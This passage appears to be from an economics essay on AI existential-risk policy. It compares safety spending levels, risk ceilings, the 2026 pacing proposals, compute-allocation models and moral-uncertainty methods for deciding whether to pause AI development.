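Jones treats extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) uses American spending on asteroid defence to test whether governments act as if they agree. She estimates that NASA's programme, which changed an asteroid's path in a 2022 test, has halved the risk from dangerous asteroids. Over ten years that lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.0012 percentage points, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's comparable figure, after allowing for ten years of ageing, is $7.5 million.

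If a life is valued at $0.75 million, the corrected model would justify no spending on AI safety unless the risk was above about 24 percent. But a low cost per life doesn't prove that a government places a low value on lives. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm would probably have paid more. Chevalier's figure would show how much the government values a life only if the government had turned down more safety at the same price. She acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if further spending were less productive, but she still thinks the United States spends too little by the usual standard.

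She offers two explanations for this. The public may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or people may want protection but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation fits better with a 2023 poll in which only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do asteroid defence at all.

Chevalier also doubts the comparison with Covid-19. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, so other countries have a reason to let it pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. Competition could make this free-riding worse for AI, since countries that want AI's economic benefits might take more risks while another country restrained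 itself.

### A planner who only minimises catastrophe

In Jones's model, every extra dollar spent on safety removes some risk, so a planner who minimizes the probability of catastrophe spends the whole budget. If the budget has no limit, the planner spends all income for ten years, leaving nothing for food. Spending the second half of that income would lower the risk only from 0.516 to 0.500 percent, but under this objective any reduction justifies the spending.

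The objective does not determine how much to spend, so in practice somebody sets a budget. The table uses Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent. Its last column gives the value per life at which an expected-value planner would choose the same budget, using the corrected units.

| Yearly safety budget | Remaining extinction risk | Value per life that justifies this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 0.97% | $26 million |
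| 5% | 0.85% | $37 million |
| 20% | 0.63% | $150 million |
| 50% | 0.52% | $3 billion |

A finance ministry that gives the planner 5 percent of GDP implicitly values a life at $37 million. If the risk started at 10 percent, the figure would be $3.7 million.

### Current spending

Actual spending is far below any of these budgets. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 post by the largest philanthropic funder in the field, reports commitments to AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 online survey of funders, add up to roughly $550 million for all philanthropy in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

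That $1.8 billion is about 0.006 percent of US GDP. Jones's modelling suggests spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with him, though he said he couldn't give an exact figure. The philanthropic total leaves out government spending and the AI companies' own safety work, which may be substantial. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the research computing power at the AI company Anthropic in one week of 2026.

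At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Counting only those lives, spending $1.8 billion is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least one in 1.9 million. Spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least about one in 11,000. An analyst can be confident that the first sum is worth spending and still have serious doubts about the second.

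### Why advice to spend more is less sensitive to the objective

In the earlier example of an AI with a 10 percent transition risk, a five-year pause halved that risk but took 82 expected years of life from each person alive today. Suppose the government instead takes a tenth of one year's consumption from everyone, about $5,600 each, and spends it on safety work that lowers the risk to 9 percent without delaying the launch. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, each person's payment is worth about six days of life.

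| What the analyst scores | Five-year pause | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction risk | 4.5 points lower | 1 point lower |
| Life-years of people alive today, if success gives 1,400 years | 82 years lost | 14 years gained |
| Life-years of people alive today, if success gives 60 years | 1 year gained | 7 months gained |

The spending helps under all three objectives, whereas the pause helps under some and does harm under others. The spending's cost is small and doesn't grow with AI's benefits. People who expect to gain more from AI lose more from a delay, but they also gain more from a safer launch. Even if success gives only 60 years of life, the spending is worthwhile if it reduces risk by at least 0.03 percentage points. Analysts can therefore agree that spending should rise from its present level, though they may disagree enormously about how far.

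This agreement holds only if safety work doesn't delay the launch. In his discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops. Safety research needs the same chips as capability research. In Gan's main scenario, a company can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, without delaying any new capability, by taking extra computing power for safety from its customers. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. If the company instead halved the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the 18-month development period would last about four months longer. Safety spending of that kind is partly a pause, so people who object to delay have the same reason to object to it.

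Safety work could also speed AI up, because methods that make a system more reliable can make it more useful. If the transition risk is 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching a year earlier adds about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel the gain in the example. Someone who wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe should then oppose the spending, while someone who cares about the life-years of people alive today might welcome it. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If they are right about most of the work that new money would fund, the case for spending more fails under a catastrophe-probability objective.

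Funding could also grow faster than anyone can use it well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that it expects to keep turning down even good proposals. A sudden rise in spending to 1 percent of GDP would bring it to about 170 times the philanthropic total expected for 2026, and much of the money would probably go to weaker projects. Lashkari suggests that a planner who distrusts the probabilities might prepare for the worst plausible case. If that case is a high risk that research can reduce, the planner should spend more. If research can't reduce the risk, the planner should spend nothing on research and look for another way to make AI safer.

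## What if catastrophe risk is capped instead of minimised?

A government could set a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe it will accept, and pursue growth, better medicine or other aims within that limit. This approach lies between minimising the probability of catastrophe and maximising expected value. If the government fixed its safety budget instead, it would have to accept whatever risk the money couldn't remove.

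### From safe investments to risk ceilings

The idea comes from finance. In a 1952 article on "safety-first" investment, the economist A. D. Roy described investors who want the lowest possible chance of a disastrous return. He supposed that they know only an investment's average return m and its standard deviation σ, a measure of how much returns vary. The chance of a return at or below a disaster level d is then at most σ²/(m − d)². If disaster means losing 2 percent, the chance of disaster is at most 25 percent for an investment with an average return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 5. For one with an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 2, it is at most about 8 percent. Roy's investor chooses the second investment because its upper bound is lower.

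Roy's investor still minimises a probability. In 1955 Lester Telser described investors who seek the highest average return among investments whose chance of disaster stays below a limit. With a limit of 30 percent, they would take the 8 percent return. Charnes and Cooper gave a general method for such problems in 1959, under the name chance-constrained programming. It grew out of work on scheduling heating oil production when nobody knows how cold the winter will be. Applied to AI, the problem is to

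maximise benefits, subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ α,

where α is the risk ceiling.

A government that caps risk must still decide which benefits to maximise. In the earlier three-option example, launching now carries a 16.4 percent risk, a year of safety research 9.2 percent and a ten-year pause 5.6 percent. The table shows which option a government would choose if it maximised the value of success and ignored any risk below the ceiling, and which it would choose if it maximised expected value.

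| Risk ceiling | Choice by value of success | Choice by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Safety research |
| 10% | Safety research | Safety research |
| 6% | Pause | Pause |
| 5% | No option qualifies | No option qualifies |

### The price of a ceiling

A ceiling that changes the decision implies a trade-off rate between life-years and risk, even if nobody states one. Take again the AI whose 20 percent transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, and a government that maximises the expected life-years of people alive today. Without a ceiling, the government launches after 8 months at a risk of 18.6 percent. The next table shows the effect of limiting the transition risk at launch. The trade-off rate is the number of expected life-years each person gives up per percentage point of risk removed when the ceiling is lowered slightly.

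| Risk ceiling | Wait | Expected life-years | Price of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 1,121 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1,075 | 13 |
| 5% | 13.2 years | 968 | 34 |
| 1% | 28.4 years | 701 | 150 |

A government with no ceiling would also wait 13.2 years if it counted extinction as an extra loss of 3,400 life-years for each person alive today, on top of their own lives. That extra loss could stand for the future generations who would never exist. It would have to be 15,000 life-years per person to justify the 1 percent ceiling. Choosing a ceiling therefore implies a value for extinction, even if the government chose it to avoid setting one.

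The weight given to added risk also changes abruptly at the ceiling. Under a 5 percent limit, a system with a 5.1 percent risk can't launch, however large its benefits, while one with a 4.9 percent risk can. In the three-option example, lowering the ceiling from 9.3 to 9.1 percent changes the advice from a year of research to a ten-year pause and reduces the expected score from 89 to 85. A sharp line may still be useful in law, because companies have less room to argue over it.

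Ceilings can also discourage testing. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 9 percent risk. The average is 5 percent, so a company is allowed to launch it under a 5 percent ceiling. A test that revealed the true risk would block the launch half the time, so a company that only wanted to launch would prefer not to run it. Someone who maximises expected value has no such reason to avoid a free test, because they can ignore the result. A government that relies on a ceiling therefore has to make testing compulsory.

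### The 2026 pacing proposals

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project followed it with four options for domestic rules:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
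- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish;
- a ban on using AI models less than about nine months old for AI research;
- a limit on existential risk, such as 1 percent per company per month.

The project considers the risk limit the best of the four if a government can run it competently, because a slower pace is only a proxy for lower risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would average their estimates. A company could then comply by slowing down, using safer but less efficient methods, or withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

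A limit of 1 percent a month is very loose. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. If three companies each stayed at the limit, the total chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30.

The number is so high because the project bases it on what is feasible rather than what is acceptable. It suggests setting the limit at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The project still aims to minimise existential risk, and treats the ceiling as a means to that end. It also warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that the system might reward short-term precautions more than long-term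 safety research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for AI to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but he does not propose a numerical ceiling. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

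In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe development is possible. He therefore weighs benefits against risk, but he doesn't say how much of one he would give up for the other. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing in general, and speed limits that stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

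One such speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considers the delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

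Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei says he wants.

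The difference matters a great deal in Gan's main scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. If companies stopped all capability research at the start but continued safety research at its usual level, the chance would fall to about 67 percent with a 12-week stop and 40 percent with a year-long one. A waiting period would probably reduce the risk less than a stop of the same length, because researchers could keep working with older models.

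### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can cap the monthly risk of catastrophe while ensuring that no advance in AI arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, in shares i, x and s that add up to 1. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. The company's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate all software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The monthly hazard is

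hazard = [run(F) + step(F) × F′] × exp(−S).

Here run(F) is the danger of operating a system with capability F, step(F) is the danger of adding each further unit of capability, and F′ is the speed at which capability rises. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Halving the speed halves the monthly danger from advancing but doubles the number of months, so slower development makes the world safer only if S grows enough in the extra time.

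Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the most capable system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. To meet the ceiling, safety research has to reduce that hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires S to reach ln 57, or roughly 4.05.

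If the company put all its computing power into safety, S would grow by 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes and reach 4.05 after 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the risk cap and the deadline, and the government would have to accept more risk or more delay.

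Even at 57 percent, the promises are hard to keep, because a company that used everything for safety would never build the system. Gan therefore looks for a policy that leaves enough computing power for development, and calls it learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and develops nothing stronger.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its full-speed path, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
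3. It uses the other seven eighths for safety research until the most capable system is ready, in month 30.

This policy meets both guarantees if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, he can neither find a policy that does so nor rule out that one exists.

At 69 percent, learn-then-replay gives the figures reported earlier for Gan's main scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, down from 75 percent at full speed, and 13 percent of five years' service value is lost. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss is fairly small because services grow so quickly that, at full speed, the first five years are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two.

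These figures follow from scenario inputs, many taken from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, safety research would need to be only about 21 percent as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 57 percent, for any policy to keep risk within the ceiling. The results also depend on early research remaining useful. If half of what researchers knew became obsolete as AI advanced, this version of learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

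### Staying under the ceiling at the lowest cost

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the company gives up less to meet the ceiling on catastrophe risk. It learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.

| Policy, at the assumed productivity | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year service value |
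|---|---|---|
| Cheapest learn-then-replay | 8% | 4.1% |
| Twelve months of learning, no customers until month 30 | 2% | 13% |

A government that wanted the most valuable services under the ceiling would choose the riskier policy, while one that wanted to minimise the probability of catastrophe would choose the safer one. Gan doesn't convert risk into service value, so his model can't show which policy has the higher expected value, but a rough comparison is possible. The safer policy removes 6 percentage points of risk and gives up another 8.9 percent of the value of five years' services, so it has the higher expected value if a catastrophe would destroy more than about one and a half times the value of those services. An irreversible loss of control over AI would surely destroy more than that. The ceiling therefore leads to a policy that a government would reject under either of the other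 objectives, because reducing risk below the limit doesn't count in the company's favour.

A monthly ceiling also does little to limit total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better only because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would control total risk directly.

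In some cases, a monthly ceiling on risk raises the total chance of catastrophe. In Gan's earlier variant with rising productivity and obsolescence, the best year-long pause starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling of 0.15 a month rules out that pause because the risk would exceed the ceiling later, when the strongest systems arrive. The best permitted pause starts in month 13.5 and leaves a 32 percent chance.

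### Fixing computing power instead of risk

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power fix the dates at which AI advances, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a ceiling on risk, the company instead slows down until it is safe enough, so the dates depend on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

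Gan's tests give people who worry mainly about catastrophe some reason to doubt that the ceiling is the better rule, even though it acts on risk directly. He compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the probability of catastrophe every time, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. The ceiling can raise the risk because it slows development late, when the existing systems are already dangerous, and so can keep them running for longer before the period ends. Minimum shares move computing power into safety research from the start.

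If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous stage. A rule against using recent models for AI research, which Gan sets at 21 months instead of nine, would raise it by 16.8 points.

### When a rival keeps going

Gan's deadline represents a rival country, but his companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the rival explicitly. In that model, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower loses much of that help as it closes the gap, and takes 12 months to catch up.

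A risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the probability that its own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the global probability if the follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own, whereas minimum shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period. A government that caps only the risk from its own companies could therefore approve a policy that makes the world more dangerous. To avoid this, it would need to judge each policy by the global probability of catastrophe, which the companion paper reports alongside the leader's own. Neither probability includes the benefits people lose while they wait.

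If both countries pause, each has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. This becomes harder because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement could advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The countries need more monitoring as the warning time shrinks. In the paper's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Joint safety research would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months.

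The AI Futures Project has separately proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these limits. Such a pause might still work, since the limits depend on assumed national gains and monitoring costs. But a planner can't just pick the pause length that would minimise catastrophe risk if everyone complied, because one side may have a reason to cheat before the pause ends.

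### Planning for what the regulator doesn't know

Gan assumes that companies follow the rules. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who knows less than the company and is unsure of the company's goals. A new technology may turn out to be good or harmful. People learn which by using it more widely or by letting time pass, but they can't reverse its spread. The company may capture more of the gains than society does, or bear less of the harm.

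Suppose the technology is worth 10 a year to society if it is good and −30 if it is harmful, and has an 80 percent chance of being good. It will be in use for two years at most, and everyone will learn which it is after the first year. Deploying it at once is worth 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4 on average. Waiting a year, then deploying it only if it is good, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so society should wait. A company that gets all of the gain but bears only a third of the harm expects 12 from deploying at once and 8 from waiting, so it won't wait unless the regulator requires it to.

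In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator wants the highest payoff it can guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however skewed its incentives are. They prove that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may spread by each date and revises the cap as public evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company privately learns something alarming and moves more slowly than the cap allows, society also gains, because the company is never more cautious than society would be with the same information.

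When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only one of the policies with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. A company therefore can't gain by waiting for the regulator to give in. The result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

The worst case in this model concerns the company. The regulator still weights the technology's good and bad outcomes by their probabilities, so its objective is expected value. If the technology in the example had a 97 percent chance of being good, deploying it at once would be worth 17.6 and waiting would be worth 9.7. The speed limit would allow immediate use despite the 3 percent chance of serious harm, whereas a regulator who minimised the probability of catastrophe would wait for the evidence.

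A speed limit restricts the technology itself, so the regulator can enforce it without estimating each company's monthly risk. But to set the limit, the regulator has to decide how good success would be and how bad failure would be. A regulator that sets a risk ceiling can avoid stating those judgments openly.

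## How can a model advise people who disagree about the objective?

A model's users may never agree on how good success or how bad extinction would be. A modeller can still narrow the users' options and show each user which of their beliefs the advice depends on.

### Reporting risk and benefit separately

A modeller can start by reporting each policy's probability of catastrophe and its benefits as two separate numbers, as Gan does. Users can then rule out some policies however they weigh risk against benefit, because another policy is both safer and more beneficial.

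The table below uses the five-year pause example, in which research during the pause lowers the transition risk from 10 to 5 percent. It also includes the safety spending that cuts the risk to 9 percent without a delay, and a pause without safety research.

| Policy | Total extinction risk | Expected life-years per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 |
| Launch now with extra safety spending | 9% | 1,274 |
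| Five-year pause with safety research | 5.5% | 1,178 |
| Five-year pause without safety research | 10.4% | 1,117 |

The pause without research is worse than launching now in both columns, so nobody who cares only about these two results should choose it. Launching now is worse than launching with the extra spending, which places a burden on each person equivalent to losing only six days of life. Choosing between the two remaining options, launching with the extra spending and pausing with research, requires a judgement about values.

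Discarding policies this way is safe only if the columns cover everything the users care about. Someone who wants governments to have more time to prepare for AI might keep a policy that looks worse in both columns. Published work often concentrates on one column. Bostrom, for example, looks for the best launch date for people alive today.

### The weight at which the advice flips

When neither policy is better on both measures, the modeller can calculate how much a user would have to value humanity's long-run future for the advice to change. Let W be the value of that future, apart from the lives of people alive today, in life-years per living person. A policy's score is then its expected life-years plus W times humanity's chance of survival:

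- launching now scores 1,260 + 0.900 W;
- the five-year pause scores 1,178 + 0.945 W.

The pause loses 82 life-years per person and raises the chance of survival by about 4.5 percentage points, so the two options score equally when W is 82/0.0453, or about 1,800 life-years per person. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 15 trillion life-years in total. The pause is better than launching now if W is higher than 1,800 and worse if it is lower.

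Fifteen trillion life-years equals 1,800 years of humanity at its present size. A user who expects humanity to last much longer than that, and who counts future people equally, should favour the pause whether the future is worth a quadrillion life-years or a thousand times more. For a user who gives future people less weight, the answer depends on that weight and on how long humanity would last. If humanity would last a million years at its present size, the pause is better as long as a year of a future person's life counts for at least 0.18 percent as much as a year of a living person's. If it would last 10,000 years, the figure is 18 percent.

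The break-even value also shows how much the answer depends on what the pause achieves.

| Transition risk after the pause | Life-years lost per living person | Gain in chance of survival | Break-even value of the future, in life-years per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 9.5 points | 210 |
| 2% | 45 | 7.5 points | 590 |
| 5% | 82 | 4.5 points | 1,800 |
| 9% | 131 | 0.55 points | 24,000 |

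The break-even value also depends on the alternative to the pause. Compared with launching now and spending more on safety, the pause loses 96 life-years and gains only 3.5 points, so the break-even value rises from 1,800 to 2,700. The modeller should therefore discard the inferior policies first, or the pause will look better than it should.

### When people are unsure of their own values

Many people have no settled view about future generations. Suppose someone has 90 percent credence (degree of belief) that only the life-years of people now alive count, and 10 percent that the far future counts fully. They could follow the theory they think more likely and launch now.

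That rule can reject a view that a person thinks is probably right, if their credence in it is split among several versions. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone with 10 percent credence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. Egoism is then the most likely single theory, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 percent. In the pause example, a person could have 40 percent credence in counting only people now alive and 20 percent in each of three theories that value the far future. Under the rule they would launch, although they are 60 percent sure that the pause is better.

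Another approach treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and averages each policy's value across the theories, weighted by credence. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach at book length. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that it tends to favour whichever theory has the most at stake. In the paper's example, humanity will last another million years on average, with 7 billion people per century who each live 100 years. Present people can give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On the view that adds up everyone's well-being, the net benefit is 99 times as large as the loss to present people. Averaging therefore favours the sacrifice if credence in that view is more than about 1 percent of credence in the person-affecting view.

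The far future dominates even more easily in the pause example. With a million-year future, W is a million life-years per living person, and its average value is W times the credence. This average exceeds the break-even value of 1,800 at any credence above 0.18 percent. At 10 percent credence, it is 100,000, about 56 times the break-even value, which strongly favors the pause.

Critics call this fanaticism. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive, averaging leads her to spend nearly all her money and energy on helping them. Averaging also doesn't always favour protecting the far future. On some theories, adding a person whose life is worth living but mediocre makes the world worse. If someone has enough credence in a demanding version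 of this view, it could outweigh the others, and a large future population would then count against the pause.

The averages also assume that the theories measure value in the same unit. Here both assign the same value to a year of life for someone now alive, and differ only in whose years count. An analyst could instead rescale each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst 0. If the only options are launching now and the five-year pause, the option ranked best by the more probable theory then always has the higher average.

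### Parliaments and bargains

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described another method, which he was developing with Toby Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to compromise. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the decision isn't left to chance. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism lives selfishly but might give some of their income to research on existential risk.

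Suppose that the government can choose any pause of up to five years, and that the transition risk falls at a steady rate from 10 to 5 percent. Ninety delegates represent people alive today and ten represent the far future. For the majority, a vote between launching now and pausing for five years carries a 10 percent chance of losing 82 life-years per person, an average loss of about 8. They would prefer any pause shorter than about eight months to that risk. The minority would prefer any pause longer than about four months to a 10 percent chance of the full five years. The two groups can therefore agree on a pause of between four and eight months, and both would also vote for the extra safety spending.

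Replying to critics of his paper on timing, Bostrom said the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a moral parliament. The launch dates in that paper would then be that caucus's opening position in the negotiations, and a person who also cares about the far future should expect to settle on a later date.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining more precise with a standard formula from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, it selects the option with the largest value of

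(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is an option's score under a theory, d is that theory's score if the bargaining fails, and p is the person's credence in the theory. The theories don't need a common unit, because doubling all of one theory's scores raises the result for every option by the same proportion.

If there are only two options, and d is each theory's worst available score, the solution is a lottery. At 10 percent credence in the far-future theory, the government would pause for five years with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise launch now. With more options, a compromise can be better for both theories than a lottery. For example, a two-year pause is better for both than a coin toss between launching now and pausing for five years, because it keeps about two thirds of the life-years at stake for people now alive and provides about half of the five-year pause's gain in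 safety.

The next table applies the methods to pauses of up to five years.

| Method | 10% credence in the far future | 50% credence in the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most probable theory | Launch now | Tie |
| Average, with life-years as the unit | 5 years | 5 years |
| Average, with each theory scaled from 0 to 1 | Launch now | 2.3 years |
| Moral parliament | 4 to 8 months | 2 to 2.8 years |
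| Nash bargaining | 7 months | 2.4 years |

Depending on the method, a person with 10 percent credence that the far future matters could therefore be advised to choose no pause or the longest one available. Choosing a method is itself a value judgement, so a modeller should report the results of several.

Bargaining avoids fanaticism, but its results depend on what happens if the bargaining fails, which nobody can observe in an imaginary negotiation. If the default were an immediate launch, every pause would be worse than no deal according to the theory that counts only living people, so the bargain could never include a pause. Results also change when the person considers several decisions together, because a worse outcome for a theory on one issue can then be traded for a better one on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better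 than bargaining. Newberry and Ord, who favour the parliament, concede that it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it votes on each pair separately. Putting every decision into one vote would solve that problem, but nobody could work out the result.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, examines a simpler compromise in which resources are divided among the causes that different theories recommend, in proportion to the credence in each theory. This could work for a charitable budget, where a tenth of the money might go to the far future. It is harder to apply to launching a superintelligent AI, because a government can do that only once.

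### Telling a dispute about values from one about estimates

People who disagree about a pause often don't know whether they disagree about values or facts. A modeller can find out by swapping one part of the model at a time. The modeller first keeps a person's probabilities and replaces their value node with their opponent's, then restores their value node and replaces their probabilities.

Suppose Ana wants to minimise the risk of extinction and thinks five years of research would cut the transition risk from 10 to 5 percent, so she recommends pausing to do the research. Ben wants to maximise the life-years of people now alive and thinks the same research would cut the risk only to 9.8 percent, so he recommends launching now.

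| Value node | Research cuts the risk to 5% | Research cuts the risk to 9.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction risk | Pause | Launch now |
| Life-years of people now alive | Launch now | Launch now |

Ana would change her advice if she accepted either Ben's values or his estimates. With his estimates, the background risk during the pause outweighs the small gain in safety. Ben would favour the pause if he accepted both Ana's values and her estimates, but not if he accepted only one of them. Neither an argument about population ethics nor new evidence about safety research would therefore change his mind on its own. He would favour the pause without changing his values if he accepted Ana's estimate of the research and also learned that a successful launch would give people only 60 years of life.

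The same test helps with safety spending. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a 1 percent extinction risk justifies spending only if future generations count, so two people can disagree about whether to spend anything solely because they value future generations differently. At a 5 percent risk, substantial spending is justified in the model even for people who give future generations no weight, so they can disagree only about how much more to spend.

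Changing the estimates can also reveal choices that people could agree on even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan varied how much a year-long pause would reduce the risk. The chance of catastrophe under one policy ranged from 43 to 58 percent, but taking computing power from customers for safety research early, instead of at a constant rate, lowered the risk in every test, by between 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

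One of Bostrom's critics argued that his ethical framework determines his conclusion and that the rest is "fancy dress-up work". The test only partly supports this. For an AI with an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, replacing Bostrom's value node with one that minimises extinction moves the best launch date from 8 months from now to 29 years from now. But with his value node unchanged, the best date still ranges from today to 31 years from now, depending on the estimates of initial risk and safety progress.

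### Who chooses the weights?

A modeller has no special authority to decide how much future people matter. In a democracy, elected officials can make that choice openly, as they already do when they set the value of a statistical life. They can use the break-even value to see what they are deciding. However, people not yet born can't vote, and governments usually give distant generations little weight.

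Even a small weight on future people may justify the pause. A government might count a year of a future person's life at 1 percent of a year of a living person's. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, that government would value the future at 10,000 life-years per living person, more than five times what the pause requires. If humanity would last only 10,000 years, it would value the future at 100 life-years per living person and should launch now.

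A moral parliament can't settle the choice of objective for a country as it might for one person. An individual can assign seats by their credence in each view, but a country would have to decide whether to assign them by the number of citizens who hold each view, and doing so would again leave out future people. Real politicians would also soon notice that the option with the most votes always won, and a secure majority would then stop making concessions.

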